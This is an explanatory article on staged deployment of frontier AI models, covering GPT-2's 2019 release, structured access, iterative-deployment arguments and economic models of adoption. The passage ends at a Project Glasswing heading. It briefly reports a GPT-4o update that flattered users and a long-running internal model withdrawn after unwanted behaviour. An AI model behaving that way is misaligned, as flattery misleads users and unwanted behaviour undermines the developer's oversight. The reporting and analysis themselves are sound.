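# Staged Deployment of Frontier AI: Regulatory Lead Time, Workforce Adjustment, Insurance and Public Visibility

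## What staged deployment means and where it began

Staged deployment is the practice of releasing a powerful AI capability in steps, to more people or with fewer limits each time, rather than to everyone at once. Suppose a company trains a model that finds security flaws in software much faster than human experts. For a month, only the company's own engineers use it. Then the company opens it to the security teams of fifty banks, hospitals and software makers so they can fix the flaws it finds. Two months later, anyone with a credit card can use it, though it refuses to write working attack code. After another six months, professionals who prove their identity can turn that refusal off. Before each step, the company can stop the rollout or change its terms, depending on what it has seen so far.

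The model in this example is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at the time. Some writers also include danger in the definition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for safety standards and licensing, reserves the term for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The definition based only on relative capability is easier to apply because it doesn't require judging how dangerous a model is, but the models that qualify change over time, and a frontier model from 2019 would not qualify now.

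Internal deployment is the use of a model by the staff and automated systems of the lab that built it. It can be a stage like any other, and it can be reversed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a long-running model, paused their access after unwanted behaviour, and restored it with new safeguards. A limited release gives access only to selected outside users. Anthropic first offered its model Claude Mythos Preview this way in 2026. A public release is open to anyone who signs up or pays, subject to ordinary terms of use. An open-weight release goes further by letting anyone download the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

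### What a developer can stage

A developer can stage a model's release by strength, publishing a small version before a large one. It can also stage the release by audience, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it first opened its language model GPT-3 only to users it had approved. A third way is by function, where customers can only query the model at first and can later fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data. Developers can also loosen safeguards in steps. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, recorded that OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 discouraged open-ended chatbots, though a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have passed. Relaxing such a rule is a stage even if the model and its customers stay the same. Finally, a developer can lower the price in steps, which is the easiest kind of staging to overlook. A spammer who needs a million messages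 a day has no use for a model that costs a dollar a message but would gain a great deal from one that costs a hundredth of a cent, so a price cut can widen access as much as ending a waiting list.

Staged deployment differs from withholding a model indefinitely because the developer plans a next step in its release. It also differs from a pause in development because it controls only who may use existing models, so the developer can keep training stronger ones at full speed.

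Staged deployment is harder to distinguish from iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing successive models regularly so that the developer and society learn from each one. Staged deployment extends a single capability to a widening series of audiences or settings. A company that sells every new model to the whole world on its first day is deploying iteratively but not in stages. Regular releases also don't guarantee that people have time to adjust. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay of early 2023 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that a developer who really wanted gradual release would wait until society had fully adapted to one model before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, had helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

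Some ordinary commercial practices resemble staged deployment. A company that sells a weaker model first is staging if it has already finished a stronger one and plans to release it after seeing how people use the weaker one. If the stronger model does not exist yet, the company is just selling what it has. A waiting list caused by a chip shortage also lets people in gradually, but its pace depends on chip deliveries. It also does not sort users by the harm they could do, so a fraudster who signed up early gets in before a hospital that signed up late. Such a list may incidentally give outsiders some extra time, but that time ends when the chips arrive, whether or not anyone is ready.

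A limited preview for paying partners counts as a stage if the company plans to widen access afterwards, even if the motive is money. Motives are usually mixed, and outsiders can check who has access more easily than why the company granted it. The motive does affect who benefits, though, because the customers who pay most for early access may not be the ones who most need time to prepare.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

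Most later discussion of staged deployment goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. Its output was startling for the time. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on topics common in its training data, though it also made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

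OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, but published a much smaller version with a paper and the code for generating text. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing as the uses the company feared. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding the full version would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

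At that point an observer could fairly have called this withholding, because OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months but had not promised to release a larger model. OpenAI added the phrase "staged release" to the announcement in a May update, defining it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The purpose was to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage. The four stages were as follows.

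| Date in 2019 | Largest model open to download | What else OpenAI released or shared |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a first analysis of how to detect them, and private access to the two larger models for research partners |
| August | 774 million | A technical report, and a model legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
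| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Code, and a model for detecting GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million; its later documents have the slightly higher counts. The exact date of the last stage comes from the technology news site Synced (2019).)

Between stages, OpenAI assessed whether the next larger model would add much risk. For the May decision it considered how easily people of different skill could get coherent text from each size, how much human help this took, and how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar. It looked for use in the wild, asked experts what uses might be going unseen, and considered how much demand there was for the models for good purposes. Four outside groups studied the 774-million-parameter model and the unreleased full model. Researchers at Cornell University tested how readily people believe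 generated disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

OpenAI released the August model with a technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, and a set of interim findings. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a model of the full size. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted a similar staged approach. In the Cornell work, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real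 *New York Times* articles. The 72% figure slightly overstates how well the model did unaided, because a person generated the samples and picked some of them for the readers, as a disinformation team would.

Detection went worse than OpenAI had hoped. The company estimated that a system in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but the available methods reached only the low to mid nineties. A website that checks a million posts would make 50,000 mistakes at 95% accuracy and 1,000 at 99.9%. The detector that OpenAI released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing it would also help people who wanted to evade it.

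OpenAI decided to release the full model on the basis of the November findings. The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, and had themselves done so for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. But OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. The Cornell group had also asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI gave the small final increase, 0.19 points compared with 0.65 for the previous step, as a reason for the release.

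The finding on misuse is weak. The public did not have the strongest model for nine months, so the lack of cases is little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released it in February. OpenAI itself wrote that it could not be aware of every threat. The credibility scores are better evidence because they compare the model OpenAI was about to release with one it had already released. But OpenAI had also feared deceptive text *at scale*, and the scores measure how convincing a single passage looks, not how cheaply someone can produce a hundred thousand.

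By November, other developers had published larger models, so the final stage no longer worked as a barrier by the time it ended. OpenAI went through with it anyway to give the field one complete example to study.

Researchers disagreed about the staged release from the start. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some saw a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI had let selected news outlets try a demonstration of the model while withholding the model from researchers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, was more favorable, explaining that OpenAI had hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models. But it warned that when the developer chooses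 who gets early access, auditors may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make the choice.

### From downloads to interfaces

OpenAI could not withdraw any version of GPT-2 once it was on the internet. After releasing the 355-million-parameter model, it could only decide whether to publish the next one. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, therefore classed GPT-2 as selective disclosure, meaning control over which information leaves the lab, and argued that this is a poor tool for technology with both good and bad uses. Recipients can pass information on, and the donor cannot take it back. Selective disclosure also does little to separate good uses from bad ones, because a smaller model is worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks. In Shevlane's words, there is "no sweet spot" at which users know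 enough for the beneficial uses only. Microsoft had the same problem with its chatbot DialoGPT. Its researchers worried about offensive outputs and published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate no text unless they found a substitute for that code online, and with the substitute they could generate anything the model was able to produce.

Shevlane's alternative is structured access. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send queries and receive answers. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access relies on two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, and the developer can build them into the model or into its own procedures,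 for instance by vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting round those rules by altering or copying the model. An open-weight release lacks controls on modification and reproduction, so anyone who downloads the model can train away the use controls built into it.

GPT-3 was an early example. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled two reasons for offering it only through an API. Sales would help pay for research, and because nobody could predict how people would use the model, it seemed safer to "broaden access over time" than to release it in a way that left the company unable to adjust access. Control over access later helped OpenAI and Microsoft disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They could not have done this if the groups had been running the models on their own machines.

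In 2019 each stage released a bigger model file, but under structured access a stage changes the permissions on a model that may itself stay the same. The developer might admit more customers, raise the limit on queries or turn on a function, and can later reverse any of these changes. This leaves the developer in control of all access, and Shevlane took seriously the objection that it concentrates power. Shevlane answered that publishing a model lets people use it as they like but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access while the developer runs the servers.

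In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) ranks six levels of release from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (people use the model on the developer's site), API access, downloadable, and fully open (everything is released, including training data). At the levels in between, access can be either gated, meaning the developer selects users, or public. More open release makes a model easier for outsiders to audit but harder for anyone to control. Reviewing releases from 2018 to 2022, Solaiman found that limited and closed access to language models had become more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' most powerful models.

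Staged release fits awkwardly as one of six levels, since a staged model moves along the gradient. Solaiman lists GPT-2 as "staged" because of how it was released in 2019, but it would count as downloadable today. A developer can also lose control of the release schedule. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

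### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 became a subject of debate again in early 2025, when the company published a statement of its safety principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI explained that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human mental work, to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, a lab could prepare only by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example. By 2025 it expected a continuous series of ever more useful systems, in which the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critical commentary, quotes the same passage with "disproportionate" instead of "outsized" and without the word "initially", which OpenAI's page now includes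 to acknowledge that it held GPT-2 back only at first.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the 2019 release of GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports his reply that the launch "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each one. He said none of the caution had rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He worried more that a company that remembers its past caution as alarmism may come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it will hold anything back.

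The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive. OpenAI's announcement and its May update discuss phishing, fake news, bias and the likelihood of replication, and neither bases the decision on a sudden arrival of AGI. The plan to evaluate the effects after each stage is close to what OpenAI later meant by learning from deployment. The harmless outcome does not settle whether the caution was excessive. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* argues that although the concerns look silly in hindsight, a gradual release exists to test such concerns while the developer can still switch the model off. This was only partly true of GPT-2, since OpenAI could cancel the next size but could not switch off the sizes already published.

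Jack Clark, one of the seven signatories of the 2019 announcement, drew a more sceptical lesson in 2024. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, when their timing, scale and severity are so hard to predict. He was concerned about government power, which tends to persist once established. A company can far more easily reverse a decision to delay a release for some months.

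Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also saw a problem with OpenAI's newer position. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, but that some of OpenAI's future systems might differ greatly from their predecessors. In 2019, the final step was small on the measure OpenAI used, and the company knew this before it published the full model because it had first given the model to outside researchers.

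## The general argument for small steps

Trager's condition, that each release should differ little from the last, is one of several on which the general case for iterative deployment depends. OpenAI made that case in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) and restated it in its safety statement of 2025. It holds that a gradual transition to very powerful AI is better than a sudden one, and that iterative deployment helps to bring one about. OpenAI doesn't number its premises, but the argument needs five:

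1. AI capabilities grow continuously, so each new system resembles the one before it.
2. Real use reveals faults that tests miss.
3. Faults that appear early are cheap, because early systems are weak.
4. Lessons from one system carry over to the next.
5. Governments, companies and the public use the time between steps to adapt.

If all five are true, a lab that worked in secret and then released one very powerful system would give no one the chance to practise. OpenAI wants to avoid such "one shot to get it right" scenarios.

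### Objections to the premises

The evidence for continuous progress is the steady improvement of models so far, which OpenAI pointed to in 2025. But if progress comes in small increments, staging seems hard to justify for many releases. When a new model is barely better than those already on sale, a month of limited access delays access for most users while protecting them from very little. This argument fails when a small average gain carries a model past a particular threshold, for instance from writing attack code that mostly fails to writing attack code that mostly works. It also assumes that the developer can distinguish such a release from an ordinary one by testing.

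Other critics deny that progress is continuous. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research agent Deep Research as releases that each felt like a jump, and expects the most important jumps to come later. One could come when an AI system no longer needs a person to check its work, since a process with a human in it can only go as fast as the human. OpenAI partly agreed in its 2023 essay, where it expected that even a transition that started slowly would happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". If so, we can learn little from the smooth early part of the curve about the part that matters most.

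The second premise, that use reveals faults which tests miss, has better support. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI later explained that its offline tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison trial had seemed to like it. The company had to roll the update back. By then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

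The episode supports the premise, but it complicates the case for a small first stage, because OpenAI ran a small trial that missed the fault. People often like flattery, so a flattering model will tend to pass a trial that measures whether users like it. A first stage catches only the faults that its users notice and its organisers look for.

A lab can also learn from use before anyone outside the company has access. In 2026, OpenAI temporarily withdrew a long-running model from its staff after it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and the company built new tests from those failures. But staff are a poor substitute for the public when a fault depends on who the user is, such as a young teenager, a lonely person or a criminal.

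The third premise is that early faults do little harm. OpenAI wants people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". But releasing even a harmless model can have serious side effects. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* argues that the main effects of ChatGPT had little to do with how people used it. Its release set off a surge of spending on language models, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped to turn it into a product company. Rivals can also learn from a released model, for instance by training their own on its outputs. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* gave a rough estimate in 2023 of the time lost to such acceleration. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. The essay called this shift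 something of an overreaction.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, named "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms, and promised to change its plans significantly if that happened. But it gave no test for recognising when the balance had shifted.

Even a fault that does little damage still harms somebody. In The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects that AI companies test their products on the public without its consent. He imagines a drug company that responds to a drug's known safety problems by selling it gradually, so that people can get a feel for it, which nobody would accept. Drug companies have to show that a product is safe and effective in trials on volunteers who gave informed consent, and they often keep studying it after approval. Mizrahi wants AI companies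 to meet the same burden of proof before a general release. He calls "gradual iterative deployment" an empty phrase because releasing a faulty product repeatedly does nothing to fix it.

The comparison with drugs is a good argument for staged release, since clinical trials also start with a few volunteers and move to larger groups. It counts against releasing to the whole public first. A limited release to people who know they are testing something, with a real possibility that the product never goes further, would meet most of Mizrahi's demands, but not all of them, because users can't consent to harm on behalf of everyone else. An experimental drug mostly affects the person who takes it, but a person who receives an AI-written scam never agreed to the scammer's trial of the model.

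The fourth premise, that lessons carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, is the hardest to check in advance. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Its successes included using GPT-4 to help write its content policies and make moderation decisions, and using o1's reasoning ability to make that model follow its rules better. The objection is that a much stronger system might defeat the safety methods that worked on weaker ones, and that the same gain in ability would make the failure more dangerous. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* gives the example of a safety researcher in the 1970s who had only industrial robot arms to study and would have learned nothing useful about today's models.

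OpenAI replies that it can change its method as risks grow. If a model became too dangerous for ordinary release, the company might test it in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or publish only tools that the model had built. These are sensible options, but a developer has to know when to switch to them. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* therefore accepts iterative deployment on the condition that developers use it "to figure out when to stop". A company that treats every harmless release as a reason to speed up the next one is drawing the wrong lesson if the next model is different in kind.

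The last premise is that institutions use the time. In 2023 OpenAI hoped that a gradual transition would let policymakers understand the technology, let the economy adapt, and allow governments "to put regulation in place". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) repeated that society has to contend with each level of capability, and that this "requires time". He also credited the GPT-2 release with leading the company to iterative deployment. He could imagine periods when OpenAI would give users less power in exchange for more resilience.

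Small steps can still add up to rapid change, because a developer can shorten the intervals between steps as it shrinks the steps. OpenAI treats pace as a separate matter in its essay, writing that slowing down might be important "to give society enough time to adapt" even if it weren't needed to solve technical safety problems.

*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* considers some arguments that moving fast now might allow more time later. The first is that if researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, later progress will depend on building larger computers, which takes time and is hard to hide. If they hold back, a system slightly smarter than people might find those improvements by itself and become much smarter before anyone noticed. The second is that a frightening but limited accident would provoke a serious response from governments, and it would be better for that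 to happen five years before the greatest danger than five months before. A third argument, about keeping a lead over less careful rivals, depends on how competition works. The essay is sceptical of all of them because they require labs to become cautious just when their products are most valuable, and governments to respond well to a crisis. If either fails to do so, moving fast will have used up time without any benefit.

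### How long should a first stage last? A toy example

Someone who accepts all five premises still needs to know how long to wait before widening access. The following example uses invented numbers to show what the answer depends on.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that has a serious fault with probability *p* = 0.1. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, a fault will do harm *H* = 100, in millions of dollars. The developer can instead release it to a small group first, for *t* months. If there is a fault, the group has a chance *d* = 0.5 of catching it, and the developer will fix any fault the group catches before the full release. Meanwhile, everyone else goes without the model, which costs them *B* = 10 per month.

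With an immediate release, the expected harm is *p*·*H* = 10. With a first stage, the full harm happens only if the fault exists and the group misses it, so the expected harm is *p*·(1 − *d*)·*H* = 5. The first stage therefore saves *p*·*d*·*H* = 5, and it costs *B*·*t*. It pays when

*p*·*d*·*H* > *B*·*t*, which means *t* < *p*·*d*·*H* / *B* = 5 / 10 = 0.5.

So a first stage is worth having here if it lasts less than half a month. This break-even point treats *d* as fixed, but a longer trial would normally catch more. Suppose instead that the group has an even chance of finding the fault in each half month. After a quarter of a month, it has a 29% chance of having found the fault, so the saving is 2.9 and the loss is 2.5. After half a month both are 5, and after a full month the saving is 7.5 and the loss is 10. The best first stage is then about a week.

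The result is sensitive to the numbers, as one would hope:

| Change to the example | Longest first stage that pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months |
| The first group already gets 80% of the benefits, so *B* = 2 | 2.5 months |
| Harm is a hundred times larger, *H* = 10,000 | 50 months |
| Harm is a hundred times larger but a hundred times less likely, *p* = 0.001 | 0.5 months |
| The fault does 80 of its 100 units of harm during the first stage | 0.1 months |
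| The small group cannot catch the fault, *d* = 0 | None |

The second row supports giving a model first to the people who would benefit most from it, because the developer can then justify making everyone else wait longer.

The fifth row shows what happens when harm does not scale with the number of users. The rule assumes that a small group does negligible harm. If the first stage does harm *h*, catching the fault prevents only *H* − *h*, and the condition becomes *p*·*d*·(*H* − *h*) > *B*·*t*. For annoying chatbot behaviour, *h* is tiny. But if the danger is that someone will use the model to make a biological weapon, a single user may be enough, so *h* is nearly as large as *H* and a first stage open to strangers prevents almost no harm. The developer can vet the first users, but careful, honest users are also unlikely to try the misuse the developer wants to know about, so vetting lowers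 *d* as well as *h*.

Some faults appear only at scale. If a thousand people use a chatbot to write job applications, they will probably benefit, but if a hundred million do, applications might become useless to employers. A trial with a thousand people would not reveal this problem, so *d* is close to zero. Under the rule, no first stage is then worthwhile, whatever its length, but the full release may still be unsafe.

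The rule also fails when harm is irreversible. Putting a monetary value on *H* implies that enough benefit could make up for the harm, which is doubtful for a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Detecting the fault may not help either. If the weights leak during a first stage, the developer can discover the leak the same day and still never get the copies back. By contrast, when a developer can roll back a bad update within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the harm from a full release is smaller and a first stage is less necessary.

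In the example, the developer learns only because people use the model. If its own testers could find as many faults in the same time, it could keep the model in the lab and avoid even the small harm of a first stage. The premises therefore support releasing early only if learning comes from use. If learning comes from waiting, they are a reason to go slowly but not to start soon. Economists have modelled both possibilities.

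### When waiting teaches

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, it causes damage in every sector that uses it, and each of those sectors has some chance of being unable to switch back. They assume that damage grows with the technology's quality because a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

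Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so every year without a disaster is mild evidence that there will never be one. A planner who believes in the disaster with probability μ revises the belief downwards at the rate λμ(1 − μ). The planner should switch a sector to the new technology when

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη · [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ].

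*Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ their growth rates, α is how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the damage it would do there. The planner discounts the future at rate ρ, and η is the chance of being stuck. The left side is the extra output from switching today. The right side is the expected loss, which is the rate at which the planner expects to end up stuck in a disaster, multiplied by the value of what the sector would then lose. That includes the old technology's output and the amount by which the new one's damage exceeds its output.

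The best path is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in sectors where it could do little damage and moving to more dangerous ones as disaster comes to seem less likely. Adoption typically starts slowly and accelerates. Surprisingly, when potential damages are large, a technology that improves faster should, after an initial period, spread more slowly. Faster improvement increases the damage if things go wrong, and also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison.

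In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, the average wait at 20 years if a disaster is coming, and the chance of being stuck at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With these values, adoption starts earlier but finishes later when the new technology improves faster. If it improves by 2.6% a year, their condition implies that the first sector should switch after about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the condition implies a first switch after about nine years, and full adoption takes almost 60.

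These numbers are no guide to how long a lab should hold a model. Part of the initial wait arises because the old and new technologies start at the same quality in the example, so switching brings no immediate gain. The rest depends heavily on how fast people learn. If a coming disaster would take 20 years on average to show itself, the probability the planner assigns to one falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. If it would take one year on average, the same fall takes one year.

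In this model, unregulated companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order if the most profitable sectors are the most dangerous for society. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but setting it requires a lot of knowledge. A simpler policy is to stage deployment by function, allowing free use in the safer sectors and banning it in the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox and prove that, in their model, some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation.

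In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a coming disaster only by waiting, and they learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave experiments with a few early sectors to future work. The model is therefore a good argument for widening access slowly, but it doesn't support OpenAI's claim that early release is itself a way to learn.

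### When use teaches

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. Its model has two periods, and the chance of discovering in the first that AI is harmful equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so there is no learning without adoption.

Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful technology would also cause damage of 4, and that both periods count equally. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm, μ, is below 1/4. With learning, and if adoption is reversible, the planner can adopt fully in the first period and stop in the second if the technology proves harmful. The expected gain is 1 − 4μ in the first period and 1 − μ in the second, so adoption is worthwhile whenever μ is below 2/5. If μ is between 1/4 and 2/5, the planner expects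 a loss in the first period, but adoption is still worthwhile because of what the planner learns.

This supports early release, but not small steps. Gans finds that if adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt either fully or not at all, because the planner learns more from a larger trial and can undo it. Partial adoption is best only if adoption is irreversible and the planner has middling beliefs about the danger. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a pessimistic one bolder.

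Gans also explains why laboratory testing may be a poor substitute for real-world use. Advance testing works well for buildings and many physical products, which behave much the same in tests as in use, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Researchers can establish in a lab that a chatbot answers homework questions correctly, but they can't easily find out what will happen to students' motivation, or to teaching, once every student has one.

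*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) comes closest to a model of staged deployment. In the first period, a developer can sell an AI system to everyone or run a beta test, which releases it to a limited number of users. In the second period, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it. The system may harm its users, and it may harm everyone else in proportion to its number of users.

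The chance that a test with *m* users produces information is (*m*/κ)^α, up to a maximum of 1. It is zero when there are no users. κ is the number of users at which information becomes certain, and α, which is below 1, determines how likely a small test is to produce information. If κ is a million, a test with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing information when α is 0.5 and a 63% chance when α is 0.1.

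When the expected harm of an immediate full release exceeds the benefit, it is always best to test on at least some people first, because the first few users add information faster than they add harm. The best number of people depends on Λ, the ratio of the expected future gain from information to the net harm of letting one more person use the system now. If certainty would require testing on the whole population and α is 0.5, the best test covers a share (0.5·Λ)² of the population. That is 4% of people when Λ is 0.4 and 16% when Λ is 0.8.

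A developer's own Λ is higher than society's because the developer bears little or none of the harm to outsiders and, Guerreiro and colleagues assume, is also more optimistic. The developer therefore tests on too many people, or skips the test when society would want one, and in the second period releases some systems that a planner would withdraw.

The usual remedy in economics is a tax equal to the harm that a firm does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails if developers are privately optimistic. A developer that expects no harm expects to pay nothing, so a charge after the fact does not deter it. A charge in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, and they would pretend to be pessimists. A direct limit on the number of users avoids the problem because the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. The regulator either allows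 full release or caps the number of users in a test, and then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome.

Learning in this model comes from use, so the model supports an early but limited release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real example of the behaviour they describe. Gans, citing a 2023 version of the paper, took beta testing to need no real adoption. In the 2026 version, that is nearly true only when α is close to zero and a handful of users can reveal everything.

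This support depends on conditions that OpenAI's argument tends to leave out. One is that the system can be withdrawn after release. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which makes information worthless, so the regulator should simply allow or forbid the system at the start. The model also has the regulator make both decisions, whereas in iterative deployment they are made by the developer, who has the incentives that lead to oversized tests and too few withdrawals. Finally, the formula always gives a small test some chance of producing information. When α is 0.5, a test on 4% of people has a 20% chance, even if certainty requires testing the whole population. The model therefore does not cover the problem of the hundred million job applications, which no small group could reveal.

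People learn from both use and time, and sometimes only from the two together, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used something for years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents a model that allows for this. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm either cares less than society does about the harms or gains more from success. The paper shows that the regulator gets the best worst-case outcome, whatever the firm privately knows, by using an adaptive speed limit. This is a cap on scale that moves as the regulator learns, and the firm may choose any scale below it. When there are finitely many possible scales, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Staged deployment with a fixed timetable would not be an adaptive speed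 limit, because its steps don't depend on what anyone has learned.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also gives a reason to wait that is separate from learning. They assume that a harmful technology can become safe over time, as governments write rules or researchers find technical fixes, and that this gets no easier, and may get harder, as the technology spreads. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy, but the regulator now sets it partly according to how quickly others can repair the weaknesses that the technology exposes.

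## Giving defenders access first

Software security is one field in which outsiders can count such repairs. There, a developer limits a model's release mainly so that selected people can use it to fix faults in everyone else's software before attackers can use the same model to find them. A beta test, by contrast, is mainly for finding faults in the developer's own model. A defender head start is a period in which defenders have a model that attackers lack.

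An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and write an exploit, which is a working attack on that flaw. A defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch to correct it, test that the patch breaks nothing else, and release it. Users then have to install the patch, which a hospital may put off for months if it can't spare the machine. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, assume that installation takes about 63 days, based on the software industry's average time to put a fix in place.

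AI models speed up finding flaws and writing exploits and patches much more than they speed up installing patches. Suppose an attacker needs four weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender needs four weeks to find and patch it and nine more to install the patch on every machine. Some machines are then open to attack from week 4 to week 13. If a new model halves the time both sides spend on everything except installation, the exposed period starts sooner, in week 2, but still lasts nine weeks. If only the defender has the new model, the period runs from week 4 to week 11, which is seven weeks.

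Defenders used to get their head start from coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and usually gives them 90 days before publishing it. Landolt and colleagues point out that this works only if attackers don't already know of the flaw, are unlikely to rediscover it before a patch is out, and take long enough to work it out from the patch that users can update first. Capable models weaken all these conditions, because anyone with access can repeat the search with little effort. The head start then depends on who has access to the best model, which is decided by the lab that built it.

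### Project Glasswing

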